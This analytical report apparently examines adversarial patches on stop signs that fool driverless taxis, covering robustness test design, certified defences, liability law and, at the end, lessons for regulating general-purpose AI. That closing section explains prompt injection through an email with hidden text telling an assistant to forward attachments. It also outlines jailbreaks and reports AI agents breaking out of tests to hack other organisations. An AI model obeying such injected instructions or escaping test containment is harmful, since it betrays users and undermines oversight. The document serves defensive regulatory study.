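*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) offers a better starting point. It recommends writing a robustness requirement as a performance requirement that holds in explicitly defined conditions. For a camera, those conditions would normally include rain or a degraded sensor, but to cover perception attacks they also have to include what the attacker can do.

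The regulator needs to limit the size and position of the patch, because no camera can read a completely covered sign. A sensible limit is that people can still recognise the sign, which a laboratory can check by showing volunteers photographs of it.

A requirement should also specify what the attacker knows. In *AdROD*, a study of a defence for object detectors, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) considered a weak attacker, who designs a patch against an undefended detector, and a strong one, who knows everything about the defended system except the random numbers it generates while driving. Other attackers fall in between. In *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026), an attack with access only to the detector's confidence scores suppressed detection in 77.5% of cases. A requirement should assume the strong attacker, because a manufacturer can't count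 on keeping its software secret for as long as the car is on the road.

Operating conditions can make an attack more effective. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) found that an altered stop sign made recognition erratic, and that severe sun glare made it worse. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) physically tested patches meant to hide people, and found that defences did worst when the camera faced the patch almost straight on and did better in brighter light. A test of a stop sign should therefore include a straight approach in poor light.

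The test should check whether the car stops, because counting the video frames in which an attack works can be very misleading for cars that remember signs. When Wang and colleagues accounted for this memory, some published sign-hiding attacks that had seemed to work 50% to 90% of the time worked at most 6.6% of the time, even when the attacker had full access to the model.

Counting frames can also make a defence look better than it is. Wu and colleagues combined the outputs of ten varied detectors, which cut the speed on their test computer from 66.9 frames per second to 5.4. At 50 km/h, a car would travel about 2.6 metres between results instead of 0.2. To address this, they added a mode that turns on the full defence only when a tracked object suddenly disappears. With this mode, the vehicle stopped safely at a patched sign in simulation. An attacker who knew about the mode would presumably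 try to hide the sign from the first frame onward, so that it was never tracked and could not trigger the full defence.

With these changes, the requirement might be: "The taxi shall stop before the line, by day or night and at speeds up to 50 km/h, when someone who knows its recognition software has covered up to 10% of the stop sign with a patch." The requirement still needs a pass mark and a way to show that the taxi meets it.

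### What 300 successful stops prove

Suppose a laboratory makes 300 independent runs, each with a different patch, and the taxi stops every time. As with the 300 patches in the taxi company's safety case, the laboratory can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%, but only for patches drawn from the same source.

If one design in 1,000 defeats the taxi, a laboratory that tests 300 random designs has a 74% chance (0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74) of finding none that work and passing the taxi. An attacker who keeps trying designs from the same source will need 1,000 attempts on average to find one that works, and can then use it on every stop sign in the city. The laboratory would need to test about 3,000 designs for a 95% chance of finding one.

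The time an attacker needs for 1,000 attempts depends on their access to the taxi's camera and software. An attacker who had both on a workbench could make an attempt every minute and finish in about 17 hours. An attacker who had to stick each design on a real sign and wait for a taxi would need almost three years at one attempt a day. Few attackers would choose designs at random, though, and a guided search like the one by Ma and colleagues would be much faster.

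*Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) distinguishes how often a model fails on randomly chosen changes from whether it fails on the worst one. The 300 runs measure how often failures occur, but an attacker looks for the worst case.

A requirement also has to specify how to count the runs, because several reasonable-looking procedures prove much less than they seem to:

- **Repeating a few designs.** Thirty runs with each of ten designs also make 300. But if all ten designs fail to fool the taxi, the laboratory can be 95% confident only that fewer than 26% of such designs would work.
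- **Splitting the runs among conditions.** Four speeds, four kinds of light and three kinds of weather make 48 combinations, or about six runs for each. Six successful stops in heavy rain at night limit the failure rate in that combination only to about 39%.
- **Trying again after a failure.** A taxi with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing each time. If the manufacturer can repeat the whole test until the taxi passes, it has about a 40% chance of success within ten attempts.

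A rule that allows no failures can also reject good cars. A taxi that fails once in 1,000 runs has a failure rate one-tenth of the 1% limit, but it would still fail a 300-run test about a quarter of the time. The regulator could allow one failure with the same confidence if the laboratory made 473 runs and everyone had agreed on that number beforehand.

### Fixed attack suites and adaptive testing

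A fixed suite is a set of attacks that every car faces. This makes the test repeatable and comparisons fair, but the result depends heavily on which attacks the suite includes. Zheng and colleagues built a large suite for person detection, with 94 types of patch and 94,000 images, and used it to test defences. One defence, which tries to find and erase patches, scored between 52 and 70 out of 100 for detection accuracy against five kinds of patch. It scored 34 and 4 against two kinds that weren't in the suite.

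After the researchers retrained this defence on part of the suite, its score against the worst kind of patch rose from 4 to 71. Another defence improved only from 18 to 22 against the same patches. Training on a suite can therefore help a model resist patches outside it, but a manufacturer can't rely on this.

In adaptive testing, a skilled team studies the car's defence and designs attacks to defeat it. Zheng and colleagues also did this, designing smoother patches to beat a defence that smooths parts of the image where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. These patches got past it more easily. A defence called PAD held up much better, but it took about 30 seconds per image, which is far too slow for a moving car.

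The history of published defences is a strong argument for adaptive testing. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that later analysis showed more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective. The inventors of these defences had tested them but had not found the attacks that worked.

In adaptive testing, a team may fail to find an attack only because it was unskilled or short of time. The requirement should therefore state the team's resources, including how many people and working days it has, how many designs it can print, and what access it has to the software. The authority could also give the team a classifier with a known weakness, and accept the team's results on the taxi only if the team finds that weakness.

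Working days alone are a poor measure of effort now that AI can do some of the searching. In March 2025, Carlini and colleagues had AI agents try to break 51 published implementations of defences, and the best agent succeeded on 21%. Agents have improved greatly since. Attackers and test teams can both use them, so the budget should also specify computing power and software tools, and the authority should update it regularly.

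### Defences with a mathematical guarantee

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch up to a given size can change the model's output for a particular image. The proof covers every patch design within that size, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

The best-known method for defending against patches is PatchCleanser, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal published in 2022. The software covers part of the image with a blank square, called a mask, and runs the classifier on the result. It repeats this with masks in different positions, arranged so that at least one completely covers any patch up to the chosen size. With that mask in place, the classifier processes only genuine parts of the sign, but it isn't known which mask that is.

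It solves this problem with a second round of masks. Let *x* be the image without a patch, *y* its correct label and *f* the classifier. The defence can certify the image if:

*f*(*x* with masks *i* and *j*) = *y* for every pair of masks *i* and *j*

Suppose the attacker's patch lies under mask 7. With mask 7 in place, the classifier gives the correct answer whichever second mask the software adds. With a different mask, say mask 12, the patch may still be visible and produce a wrong answer, but adding mask 7 as the second mask covers the patch and corrects the answer. A wrong answer therefore always changes under at least one second mask, so the software can identify the correct answer as the one that stays the same throughout the second round.

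*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to German road signs. To certify an image, the classifier had to be right under all 666 combinations of one or two masks from a set of 36. With ordinary training, 4.8% of images were certified. None of the 651 speed-limit images qualified, because signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same once a mask hides the digits. Training the classifier on masked signs raised the share of certified images to 60.0%.

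The table compares this with recent results on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the system labels correctly with a guarantee. The ImageNet figures come from *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) and *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026).

| Images | Defence | Patch, as share of image | Certified accuracy | Source |
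|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road signs | PatchCleanser, ordinary training | 2.4% | 4.8% | Saxena and colleagues |
| Road signs | PatchCleanser, trained on masked signs | 2.4% | 60.0% | Saxena and colleagues |
| ImageNet | PatchCleanser | 2% | 62.1% | Lyu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | PatchCURE, a faster successor | 2% | 53.4% | Zhou and colleagues |
| ImageNet | MRCert | 2% | 39.5% | Zhou and colleagues |

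Lyu and colleagues also report 75.5% for their own method, which uses a single round of masks. That figure warrants caution because, when the predictions disagree, the method chooses a label that appears a set number of times, and an attacker who controls some of the predictions might be able to make a wrong label appear exactly that often.

The guarantee covers only a single small patch. If a stop sign 75 centimetres wide filled the image, a patch covering 2.4% of the image would be a sticker about 12 centimetres square. PatchCURE couldn't certify any ImageNet image against two patches that each covered about 4.6% of it. Saxena and colleagues also worked with images that already contained a sign, whereas a car first has to find the sign in a street scene. Their best certified system made more errors when there was no attack, misreading 6.3% of clean images, compared with 0.8% for an ordinary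 classifier.

Another problem is that a laboratory certifies a clean image whose correct label it knows, while a car on the road may see only the patched sign. Zhou and colleagues proved that the usual condition can never certify an image on which a patch has fooled the classifier, because masking the patch changes the answer. The car may still read the sign correctly, but it can't verify that this reading is guaranteed. MRCert was designed to solve this. In a test with patches covering about 0.5% of the image, it correctly labelled and certified 35.1% of the images on which the patch had fooled the classifier.

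Another option is certified detection, which guarantees an alarm when a patch causes a wrong answer, instead of guaranteeing the right answer. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) developed it further in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*. An alarm might be enough for a taxi, which could slow down and treat the junction as if it had a stop sign. But an attacker could then set off alarms on purpose to hold up traffic.

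Certificates are already useful partial evidence. A car that keeps signs in memory needs to read each one correctly only once, so a regulator could require at least one certified image during each approach to a sign, early enough for the car to stop. The regulator would still have to rely on adaptive testing for larger patches or several patches at once.

### From a risk target to a pass mark

Safety engineers normally derive a pass mark from the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes how this works under ISO 21448. The company chooses a benchmark, such as the risk from human drivers, uses it to set a limit on harm, and turns that limit into test targets with clear pass and fail criteria.

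The hard part is getting from harm on the road to errors in perception. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which describes the method BMW used for its first Level 3 system, breaks the risk in each type of scenario into four factors:

injury rate = rate of the scenario × chance the car fails × chance of a collision × chance of an injury

In one of its illustrative examples, a car has stopped partly in the lane ahead. This happens once every 50 hours of driving, a failure to react always causes a collision, and one collision in ten is fatal. If the limit is one death in a billion hours, the system may fail in only one out of two million such encounters, so the perception system has to be at least that reliable.

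No company could stage two million encounters on a test track, so the framework relies on redundancy. In another example, a camera, a radar and a lidar each face 1,000 pedestrians. The camera misses none, the radar misses one and the lidar misses two. If the car brakes whenever two sensors agree, and their errors are independent, the estimated chance of failure is about 1 in 90,000. Testing the complete system would take about 100 times as much data to support the same estimate.

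An attack undermines both parts of this calculation. If someone designs an object to fool two sensors at once, the sensors' errors are no longer independent. The stop sign has little redundancy even without an attack, because only the camera can read it. The rate of the scenario is a bigger problem. Engineers can count how often cars stop partly in a lane, but patches on signs have no natural frequency, because people decide when to use them.

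Suppose the limit is one serious injury in a billion hours. Suppose also that a patch fools the taxi half the time, one missed stop in 50 leads to a collision, and one collision in ten causes a serious injury. The limit then allows one encounter with a patched sign per million hours. A fleet of 1,000 taxis, each driving 4,000 hours a year, could have four encounters a year. If the taxis pass one junction 200 times a day, a single patch there would use up the fleet's yearly allowance in about half an hour.

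A more workable approach is to assume that an attack happens and limit the harm it can do:

expected injuries per attack = passes before someone stops the attack × chance the car fails × chance of a collision × chance of an injury

If the patch stays up for one day, the expected harm is 200 × 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.2 serious injuries. Reducing the taxi's failure rate to 1% lowers this to 0.004, or one serious injury per 250 attacks. The regulator doesn't need to know how often people will attack, but it still has to decide how much harm per attack is acceptable. It should also assume a dangerous junction, as in a threat analysis.

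### Regulating the process and watching the road

A regulator could regulate the manufacturer's process instead of setting a pass mark. For example, it could require every manufacturer to commission adaptive testing once a year and repair the weaknesses found. Such a rule would keep up with new attacks better than a fixed test. But without a minimum level of performance, a company could follow the process carefully and still sell a taxi that misses half of all signs with adversarial patches.

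Field monitoring is the other main alternative. ISO 21448 already includes activities during operation that feed newly discovered problems back into development (*STEAM & MoSAFE*, 2023). The BMW framework also lets the company temporarily switch the system off on particular stretches of road.

Under the formula for harm per attack, stopping the attack within a day instead of a week cuts the expected harm by a factor of seven. But if the patch works half the time, the taxis still miss about 100 stops that day, and the company has to notice the attack before it can respond. Monitoring is therefore useful alongside a robustness test but a poor replacement for it. An authority can at least test the company's response by reporting an imaginary attack and timing how long the company takes to reroute its taxis.

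### A model requirement for the patched stop sign

The requirement below is an illustration. No authority has adopted it, and its numbers are judgements that a regulator would need to debate.

> **Illustrative requirement.** Under the conditions below, the taxi shall stop completely before the line at a junction where the stop sign is not on the taxi's map and someone has attached a printed patch to the sign.

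| Element | Specification |
|---|---|
| Patch | One or two flat pieces anywhere on the sign, covering up to 10% of its face in total; at least 19 out of 20 volunteers still recognise the sign |
| Attacker's knowledge | The production recognition software and its defences, but not random numbers generated while driving |
| Driving conditions | 20 to 50 km/h; daylight, low sun and darkness; dry weather and rain; drawn at random for each run |
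| Part A: fixed suite | 300 unpublished designs, one run each, with no missed stops |
| Part B: adaptive testing | Four independent specialists have 30 working days, a stated amount of computing power and 100 printed designs to try on the track; the taxi then makes 300 new runs past their most effective design, with no missed stops |
| Control runs | 100 runs through junctions without a stop sign, with at most two needless stops |
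| Repeat tests | The manufacturer reports every official attempt and may not resubmit unchanged software after a failure |
| After approval | The company keeps taxis away from an affected junction within 24 hours of learning of an attack; the authority repeats Part B every year and after each retraining of the model |

The sign is missing from the map because temporary signs may not be mapped, and a taxi could otherwise pass the test by relying on the map alone. The control runs prevent a taxi from passing the test by stopping at every junction. In Part B, the 300 final runs must be new because the team used the earlier results to choose its best design, and some of that design's success may have been luck.

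The test would be expensive, but not unreasonably so. At the pace of Wang and colleagues' tests, the 700 official runs would take at least 33 hours per car, in addition to the specialists' 120 working days. Manufacturers that buy the same camera and software from one supplier could share the cost of the specialists' search, though each car would still need its own runs.

A taxi that passed could still miss up to about 1% of stops with the best patch the team found, or about two stops a day at a junction with 200 passes a day. A better-funded attacker might find a more effective patch. Part B would be difficult to include in an American federal standard because those standards must be objective. A type-approval authority has more freedom to use such evidence, provided it can find specialists skilled enough at attacking cars.

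## Who answers for a tricked vehicle, the attacker or the manufacturer?

Suppose someone sticks an adversarial patch on a stop sign. A driverless taxi misses the sign, enters the junction and hits a car, badly injuring its driver. The attacker may have committed a crime by placing the patch. The taxi's manufacturer may also owe the driver compensation, depending on how safe the taxi was.

The crash is hypothetical, and *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) also uses hypothetical cases. None of the court decisions it discusses involves a misled vehicle, so any answer rests on statutes and on rulings about other matters.

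### Endangering road users

England and Wales already have an offence well suited to prosecuting the attacker. Section 22A of the Road Traffic Act 1988 covers anyone who intentionally interferes with a vehicle or with traffic equipment, such as a road sign, without lawful authority or reasonable cause. The danger must be obvious to a reasonable person. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, concluded in a joint report on automated vehicles in January 2022 that the offence could cover defacing a sign, blocking a sensor or confusing a lidar with a laser.

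Under the statute, the reasonable person is assumed to know whatever the attacker knew, so a patch's danger may count as obvious even if most people would see a harmless sticker. Someone who designed the patch to defeat cars therefore has little defence, but someone who copied it because it looked good might escape conviction. The prosecution must prove that the attacker meant to interfere with the sign, but not that they wanted a crash.

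Criminal damage is another possible charge, though a less certain one. One English court treated water-soluble paint on a pavement as damage, but another decided that spit on a raincoat was not, because it came off easily. A sticker that peels off cleanly might or might not count as damage.

The Commissions also considered a new offence of tampering with the infrastructure that automated vehicles rely on. Most respondents saw merit in it, but the Commissions decided against it because existing offences covered almost all such tampering. The exceptions were trivial acts, such as splashing mud on a sign, that caused no real damage and weren't dangerous enough for section 22A.

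Section 22A doesn't apply in Scotland. Prosecutors there could charge the attacker with culpable and reckless conduct, a flexible common-law offence, or with culpable homicide if someone died.

### Is it hacking if nobody enters a computer?

A computer-crime charge is harder to justify. Calo and colleagues examined whether the main American anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, would support one. In their example, the founder of a driverless-car company defaces stop signs near a competitor's plant, and one of the competitor's cars misses a sign and crashes.

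The founder has not accessed the car's computer, so the ban on unauthorised access is a poor fit. The Act also prohibits knowingly causing the transmission of "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damaging a protected computer without authorisation. Courts interpret "protected computer" so broadly that a car's computer would almost certainly qualify. The case would depend on whether a sign transmits information and whether the patch damages the computer.

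A prosecutor could argue that the altered sign sends false information to the camera. In *United States v. Mitra*, a court treated a radio signal that jammed a police and emergency dispatch system as a transmission. Calo and colleagues observe that courts tend to interpret the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act more broadly when public safety is at stake. To show damage, the prosecutor could cite a case about a flood of calls and emails to a business, in which the court held that reducing someone's ability to use a system or its data can count as damage.

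The defence could reply that the founder bypassed no security measure and that the detector still works as built. In *United States v. Kane*, a gambler found a sequence of buttons that made an electronic poker machine declare him the winner. The court declined to apply the Act because he had not circumvented any security. The founder also found an input that the designers did not anticipate.

Calo and colleagues consider the answer unclear. The defence seems to have the better argument in the case of the patch, because a change to the scenery is a "transmission" only in a very loose sense. Its argument is weaker for the laser phantom, because that attacker does send a signal to the car, much as the jammer did in *Mitra*.

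A broad interpretation would also have awkward consequences. If putting a patch on a sign is hacking, then arguably so is wearing make-up that stops a face-recognition camera from identifying the wearer. The Act doesn't require proof of harm for some government computers, so wearing such make-up at an airport might become a federal crime. The Act also punishes attempts, so someone who puts a patch on a sign might be guilty of trying to attack every car that passes, including those with human drivers.

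Researchers face a risk too, because the Act has no exception for security research. Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, found that courts disagreed about how to interpret the Act. The Supreme Court settled part of that disagreement in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), but that case concerned a person who misused access he already had, so it doesn't resolve the question of the patch.

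British law is similarly unclear. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 prohibits unauthorised access to a computer. Its aggravated offence, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, covers an unauthorised act "in relation to a computer" that risks serious harm. A prosecutor might try to apply that phrase to an adversarial patch, but the Law Commissions discussed the Act only in connection with hacking and relied on section 22A of the Road Traffic Act 1988 for interference with signs.

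### What the UK enacted

The Commissions recommended only small changes to the law on interference. One was to make clear that the existing offence of tampering with a vehicle's "mechanism" covers its sensors and software. Another was a more serious version of section 22A for interference that leads an automated vehicle to kill or seriously injure someone. Prosecutors could already try a manslaughter charge after a death, and one succeeded in 2012, but legal scholars criticised that conviction because section 22A requires only something close to negligence.

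Among consultation respondents, 91% supported the more serious offence. One objection was that it would be unfair to punish interference with automated vehicles more heavily, since people often can't tell them from ordinary cars. The Commissions had some sympathy with this objection and urged the government to consider extending the offence to ordinary vehicles.

Parliament did not do so in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. Section 54 adds an offence to the Road Traffic Act, section 22B, with a maximum sentence of 14 years in England and Wales. It requires an "authorised automated vehicle", so an attacker who used the same patch to cause a fatal crash by a Level 2 car would not face this charge.

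The Act also narrows the offence in a way the Commissions did not recommend. The interference must cause the vehicle to commit a traffic infraction, and that infraction must cause the death or injury. Running a stop sign should qualify, but braking hard for a phantom obstacle created by a laser might not, even if the car behind hits the taxi.

The table compares the offences in England and Wales. Some of the entries are judgements, since the statutes mention neither patches nor phantoms.

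| Attack | Endangering road users (22A) | Tampering | Computer misuse | Causing death or serious injury (22B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on a stop sign | Yes, if obviously dangerous | No | Doubtful | Yes, if the taxi runs the sign |
| Laser phantom | Yes, if obviously dangerous | Doubtful | Doubtful | Only if braking is an infraction |
| Malware in the lidar | Yes, if obviously dangerous | Yes | Yes | If it causes an infraction |

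Section 22B did not take effect when the Act passed, and the official text of section 54 marked it "prospective" (not yet in force). The wider tampering offence has applied since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*. It covers equipment "in or on the vehicle" and the software stored there, so it doesn't cover tampering with a road sign.

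### The 2015 Jeep recall

For the manufacturer, the question is whether a weakness that does harm only if someone exploits it counts as a defect. The closest American precedent is a Fiat Chrysler recall. On 21 July 2015 a magazine described how researchers had remotely interfered with a vehicle's brakes, steering and engine, and NHTSA asked for a recall the same day.

An internal committee at FCA US, Fiat Chrysler's American business, decided on 23 July that the vulnerability was not a "Defect" (FCA US, 2015). The company still announced a safety recall that day, and its letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, states that it "has decided that a defect, which relates to motor vehicle safety, exists". The recall covered 1,416,903 vehicles, according to FCA US's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2017).

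Nobody is known to have been hurt. According to its summary in *Jeep Defect Investigation RQ15004*, NHTSA reviewed 30 complaints and reports from people who suspected hacking, 26 of which came after the article, and confirmed none.

This part of the precedent applies well to a patched sign. A manufacturer may have to recall a car because a demonstration has shown what a criminal could do to it, even before anyone has crashed. A company that received good evidence about a patch could not dismiss that evidence just because only researchers had used the patch.

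Other parts of the recall apply less well to attacks on perception. The letter to owners described the defect as a risk of "unauthorized and/or unlawful access", but an adversarial patch gives nobody access. The researchers had also exploited a communications port that was open by mistake and that the mobile network operator could block, whereas sensitivity to adversarial patches is a common property of neural networks, and no known update removes it completely. Because the company agreed to the recall, no court had to decide whether the vulnerability was legally a defect.

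The precedent would be most useful against a car that does much worse than its rivals, such as the one car that Wang and colleagues fooled out of the four production cars they tested. NHTSA could point to the other three as evidence that a safer design was possible.

### The EU's new liability rules

In the EU, the injured driver can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, covers products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under its 1985 predecessor. For years to come, two identical taxis that miss the same patched sign could therefore fall under different rules.

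Under the new directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider all the circumstances, including "safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements". For a car, the obvious source of these requirements is UN Regulation 155, so the argument over whether an altered sign is a cyber threat could come up again in court. It would matter less there than in type approval, because a court that decided the patch had nothing to do with cybersecurity could still find that people are entitled to expect a driverless taxi to stop at a sign they can plainly read.

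A manufacturer could still be liable even if the vehicle had type approval. Compliance with the law is a complete defence only if complying caused the defect, and no rule requires a manufacturer to build a classifier that adversarial patches can fool.

If a defect in the taxi and the attacker's act together cause the harm, Article 13 rules out any reduction in the manufacturer's liability. The 1985 directive had a similar rule, but the new directive's recitals, in the text from the Council of the EU, give the example of "a third party exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability". The injured driver could therefore recover everything from the manufacturer, even if the court thought the attacker far more to blame. This helps when nobody has caught the attacker or the attacker has no money.

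Even with Article 13, the injured driver still has to prove that the taxi was defective and that the defect caused the crash. The directive makes this easier. Once the driver has presented a plausible claim, the manufacturer must disclose relevant evidence, which could include its risk assessment and any tests with patches. If it refuses, the court presumes a defect. The court must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the driver shows that a defect is likely. The recitals give machine learning as an example of such complexity.

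The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions, but it would have little evidence if it had never tested its classifier against patches. The directive may therefore encourage tests that no approval authority requires. The driver may also lack evidence, if the attacker removed the patch before anyone photographed the sign.

A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. That defence looks weak for patches on stop signs, which researchers have studied openly since 2017. It might work for a new kind of attack, but probably not for long. If the manufacturer controls the taxi's software, it can be liable for failing to supply an update needed to keep the vehicle safe. The recitals make an exception if the owner, such as a taxi operator, doesn't install an update the manufacturer supplied.

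In Britain, which is outside the new directive, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the vehicle's insurer to compensate people injured in an accident that an automated vehicle causes while driving itself. The insurer can then claim from anyone else who is liable, including the attacker or the manufacturer. Injured people therefore avoid a technical dispute about neural networks, but the insurer may still face one. The Law Commissions found it uncertain how far British product liability law, based on the 1985 directive, applied to over-the-air software updates, and noted that opaque algorithms make a defect hard to prove.

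In Britain, if the phantom obstacle makes the taxi stop and a chain of cars collides behind it, it is also unclear whether the taxi "caused" the accident. The Commissions discussed a very similar example and left the question to the courts.

### Is it just vandalism?

A manufacturer could argue that the case is ordinary vandalism. People have long stolen, painted and turned road signs, and human drivers have crashed as a result. People blame the vandal for those crashes and don't expect the carmaker to pay. Making the manufacturer pay would turn it into an insurer against other people's crimes, even though it doesn't own the sign and can't guard it. The road authority can inspect the sign and replace it.

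This argument is convincing if the sign is missing or covered by a bag. A careful human driver might also have entered the junction, so the crash is weak evidence of a flaw in the taxi's design. The argument is much less convincing if the sign has a patch on it that people overlook. A human driver would have stopped, so the crash resulted from a difference between the taxi's recognition software and human sight. The road authority is also unlikely to replace a sign that looks fine to its inspectors. Only the manufacturer and its suppliers can retrain the classifier or make the taxi check its map.

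The manufacturer could still object that it can reduce the weakness but not eliminate it. That is a good reason not to treat every successful patch as proof of a defect. A court could instead consider whether people could still read the sign, whether researchers had already published the type of attack, and whether an available safeguard would have stopped the taxi. If all three are true, the vandalism argument shouldn't protect the manufacturer, although the attacker should still face prosecution.

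Calo and colleagues similarly argue that a manufacturer that fails to anticipate this kind of trickery is as irresponsible as one with poor security. They suggest that the US Federal Trade Commission, which already acts against companies with inadequate security, could treat poor resilience to known attacks as an unfair practice. It could do this without deciding that putting a patch on a sign is hacking, so a stricter duty for manufacturers would not require treating everyone who fools a camera as a computer criminal.

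## What can rules for general-purpose AI learn from vehicle regulation?

Deliberately misleading inputs also work on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to summarise their email, and one message contains hidden text telling it to forward recent attachments to a stranger. If the assistant follows that instruction, the sender has carried out a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model processes. This closely resembles the patched stop sign because in both cases the attacker alters something the system will encounter and doesn't need to break into a computer.

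A jailbreak is a prompt that defeats a model's restrictions, for example by getting it to explain how to make a weapon. The attacker is usually the user, so the closest equivalent in a car is a driver who rigs the steering wheel to make the system detect hands on it when there are none.

The EU's main guidance for advanced models doesn't mention cars, so any lesson from vehicle regulation is an inference, apart from a few points that critics of the AI rules have made independently.

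### What the rules ask of model providers

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" (Future of Life Institute, *Article 55*). Adversarial testing means attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses. Under the European Commission's *Recital 114*, providers should evaluate a model in particular before first putting it on the market, and either they or independent outsiders may do the testing.

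The duty covers only models with "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes such risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The testing is meant to find and reduce systemic risks, so a jailbreak that helps someone make a biological weapon clearly matters, but a prompt injection that exposes one person's email probably doesn't, unless the same trick works on millions of assistants.

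The Code of Practice describes one voluntary way to comply, and *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* is much more specific about attacks than UN Regulation 155 is about cameras. It requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" and gives the examples of jailbreaking and of fine-tuning attacks, in which someone retrains a model to remove its restrictions.

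The Code also requires testers to be at least as good at drawing out a model's dangerous abilities as the people likely to misuse it. They need suitable access, which can include a version with the fewest safeguards, and the Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one already assessed or the company can't find anyone qualified. These conditions resemble the adaptive testing proposed for the patched stop sign, but the Code sets no limit on how often a jailbreak may succeed. Each company defines its own risk levels and justifies why the remaining risk is acceptable.

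The company sends its report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, by the time it releases the model, but it doesn't have to wait for permission. In this respect, the EU's approach to AI models is closer to American self-certification than to type approval.

The AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). On 24 August the office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

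OpenAI and Anthropic received requests in October about AI agents that had broken out of tests and hacked other organisations. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month, but the Commission said it was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). These incidents give little indication of how much resistance to jailbreaks or prompt injections the AI Office will expect, because they involved neither.

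### How models differ from cars

| | Driverless taxi | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Range of use | Defined roads, speeds and weather | Almost any task involving text, images or software |
| Typical failure | The taxi doesn't stop at the sign | The model gives dangerous help or obeys a hidden instruction |
| Cost of another attempt | A new print and another taxi driving past | Another message, sent from anywhere |
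| Before sale in the EU | An authority's permission | A report, but no permission |

The success rate of attacks on a model is hard to interpret when attackers can easily make many attempts. Suppose each variation of a jailbreak has a 1 in 10,000 chance of working, independently of the others. An attacker who automates 30,000 attempts has about a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). At one attempt per second, this takes a little over eight hours. A provider might notice and block the account, but it can't do that if the attacker has downloaded the model.

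Failures are also harder to recognise. Anyone can see whether a taxi stopped, but two biologists may disagree about whether a model's answer would help someone make a weapon.

### Attacks between safety and security

With cars, the safety assessor and the cybersecurity assessor can both leave patched road signs out of their assessments. The Code largely avoids this problem for jailbreaks by naming them in its safety commitment. Its separate security commitment covers protecting the model from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release.

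The Code doesn't mention prompt injection by name. It fits more naturally under the safety commitment, because the attacker doesn't steal the model and the Code mentions jailbreaking only as an example of adversarial pressure. But the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) lists indirect prompt injection among cybersecurity risks. A company that follows both codes could easily assign the problem to two teams, or to neither. Experience with cars suggests that the EU should name the attack and each company should make one team responsible for it.

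Another gap is that Article 55 binds the company that provides the model, but not one that only builds an email assistant with it. Under Regulation 155, by contrast, the carmaker is responsible for the finished vehicle and must manage risks from its camera supplier. Under the Code, model providers should consider foreseeable uses in other companies' software, but the company that builds the email assistant decides whether the assistant can send files without asking the user.

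The comparison with cars is weaker for oversight. A car's safety and cybersecurity assessors may work separately, but the AI Office receives one report covering both kinds of safeguard, so a careful reader could notice an attack that neither part covers.

The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic raise a related problem of scope. The AI Act exempts research, and lawyers dispute whether the Act covers what happened during the companies' tests, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. An exemption that is reasonable in general can leave it unclear which rules cover a serious danger, as with the exclusion of cybersecurity threats from ISO 21448.

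### Auditing the company instead of measuring robustness

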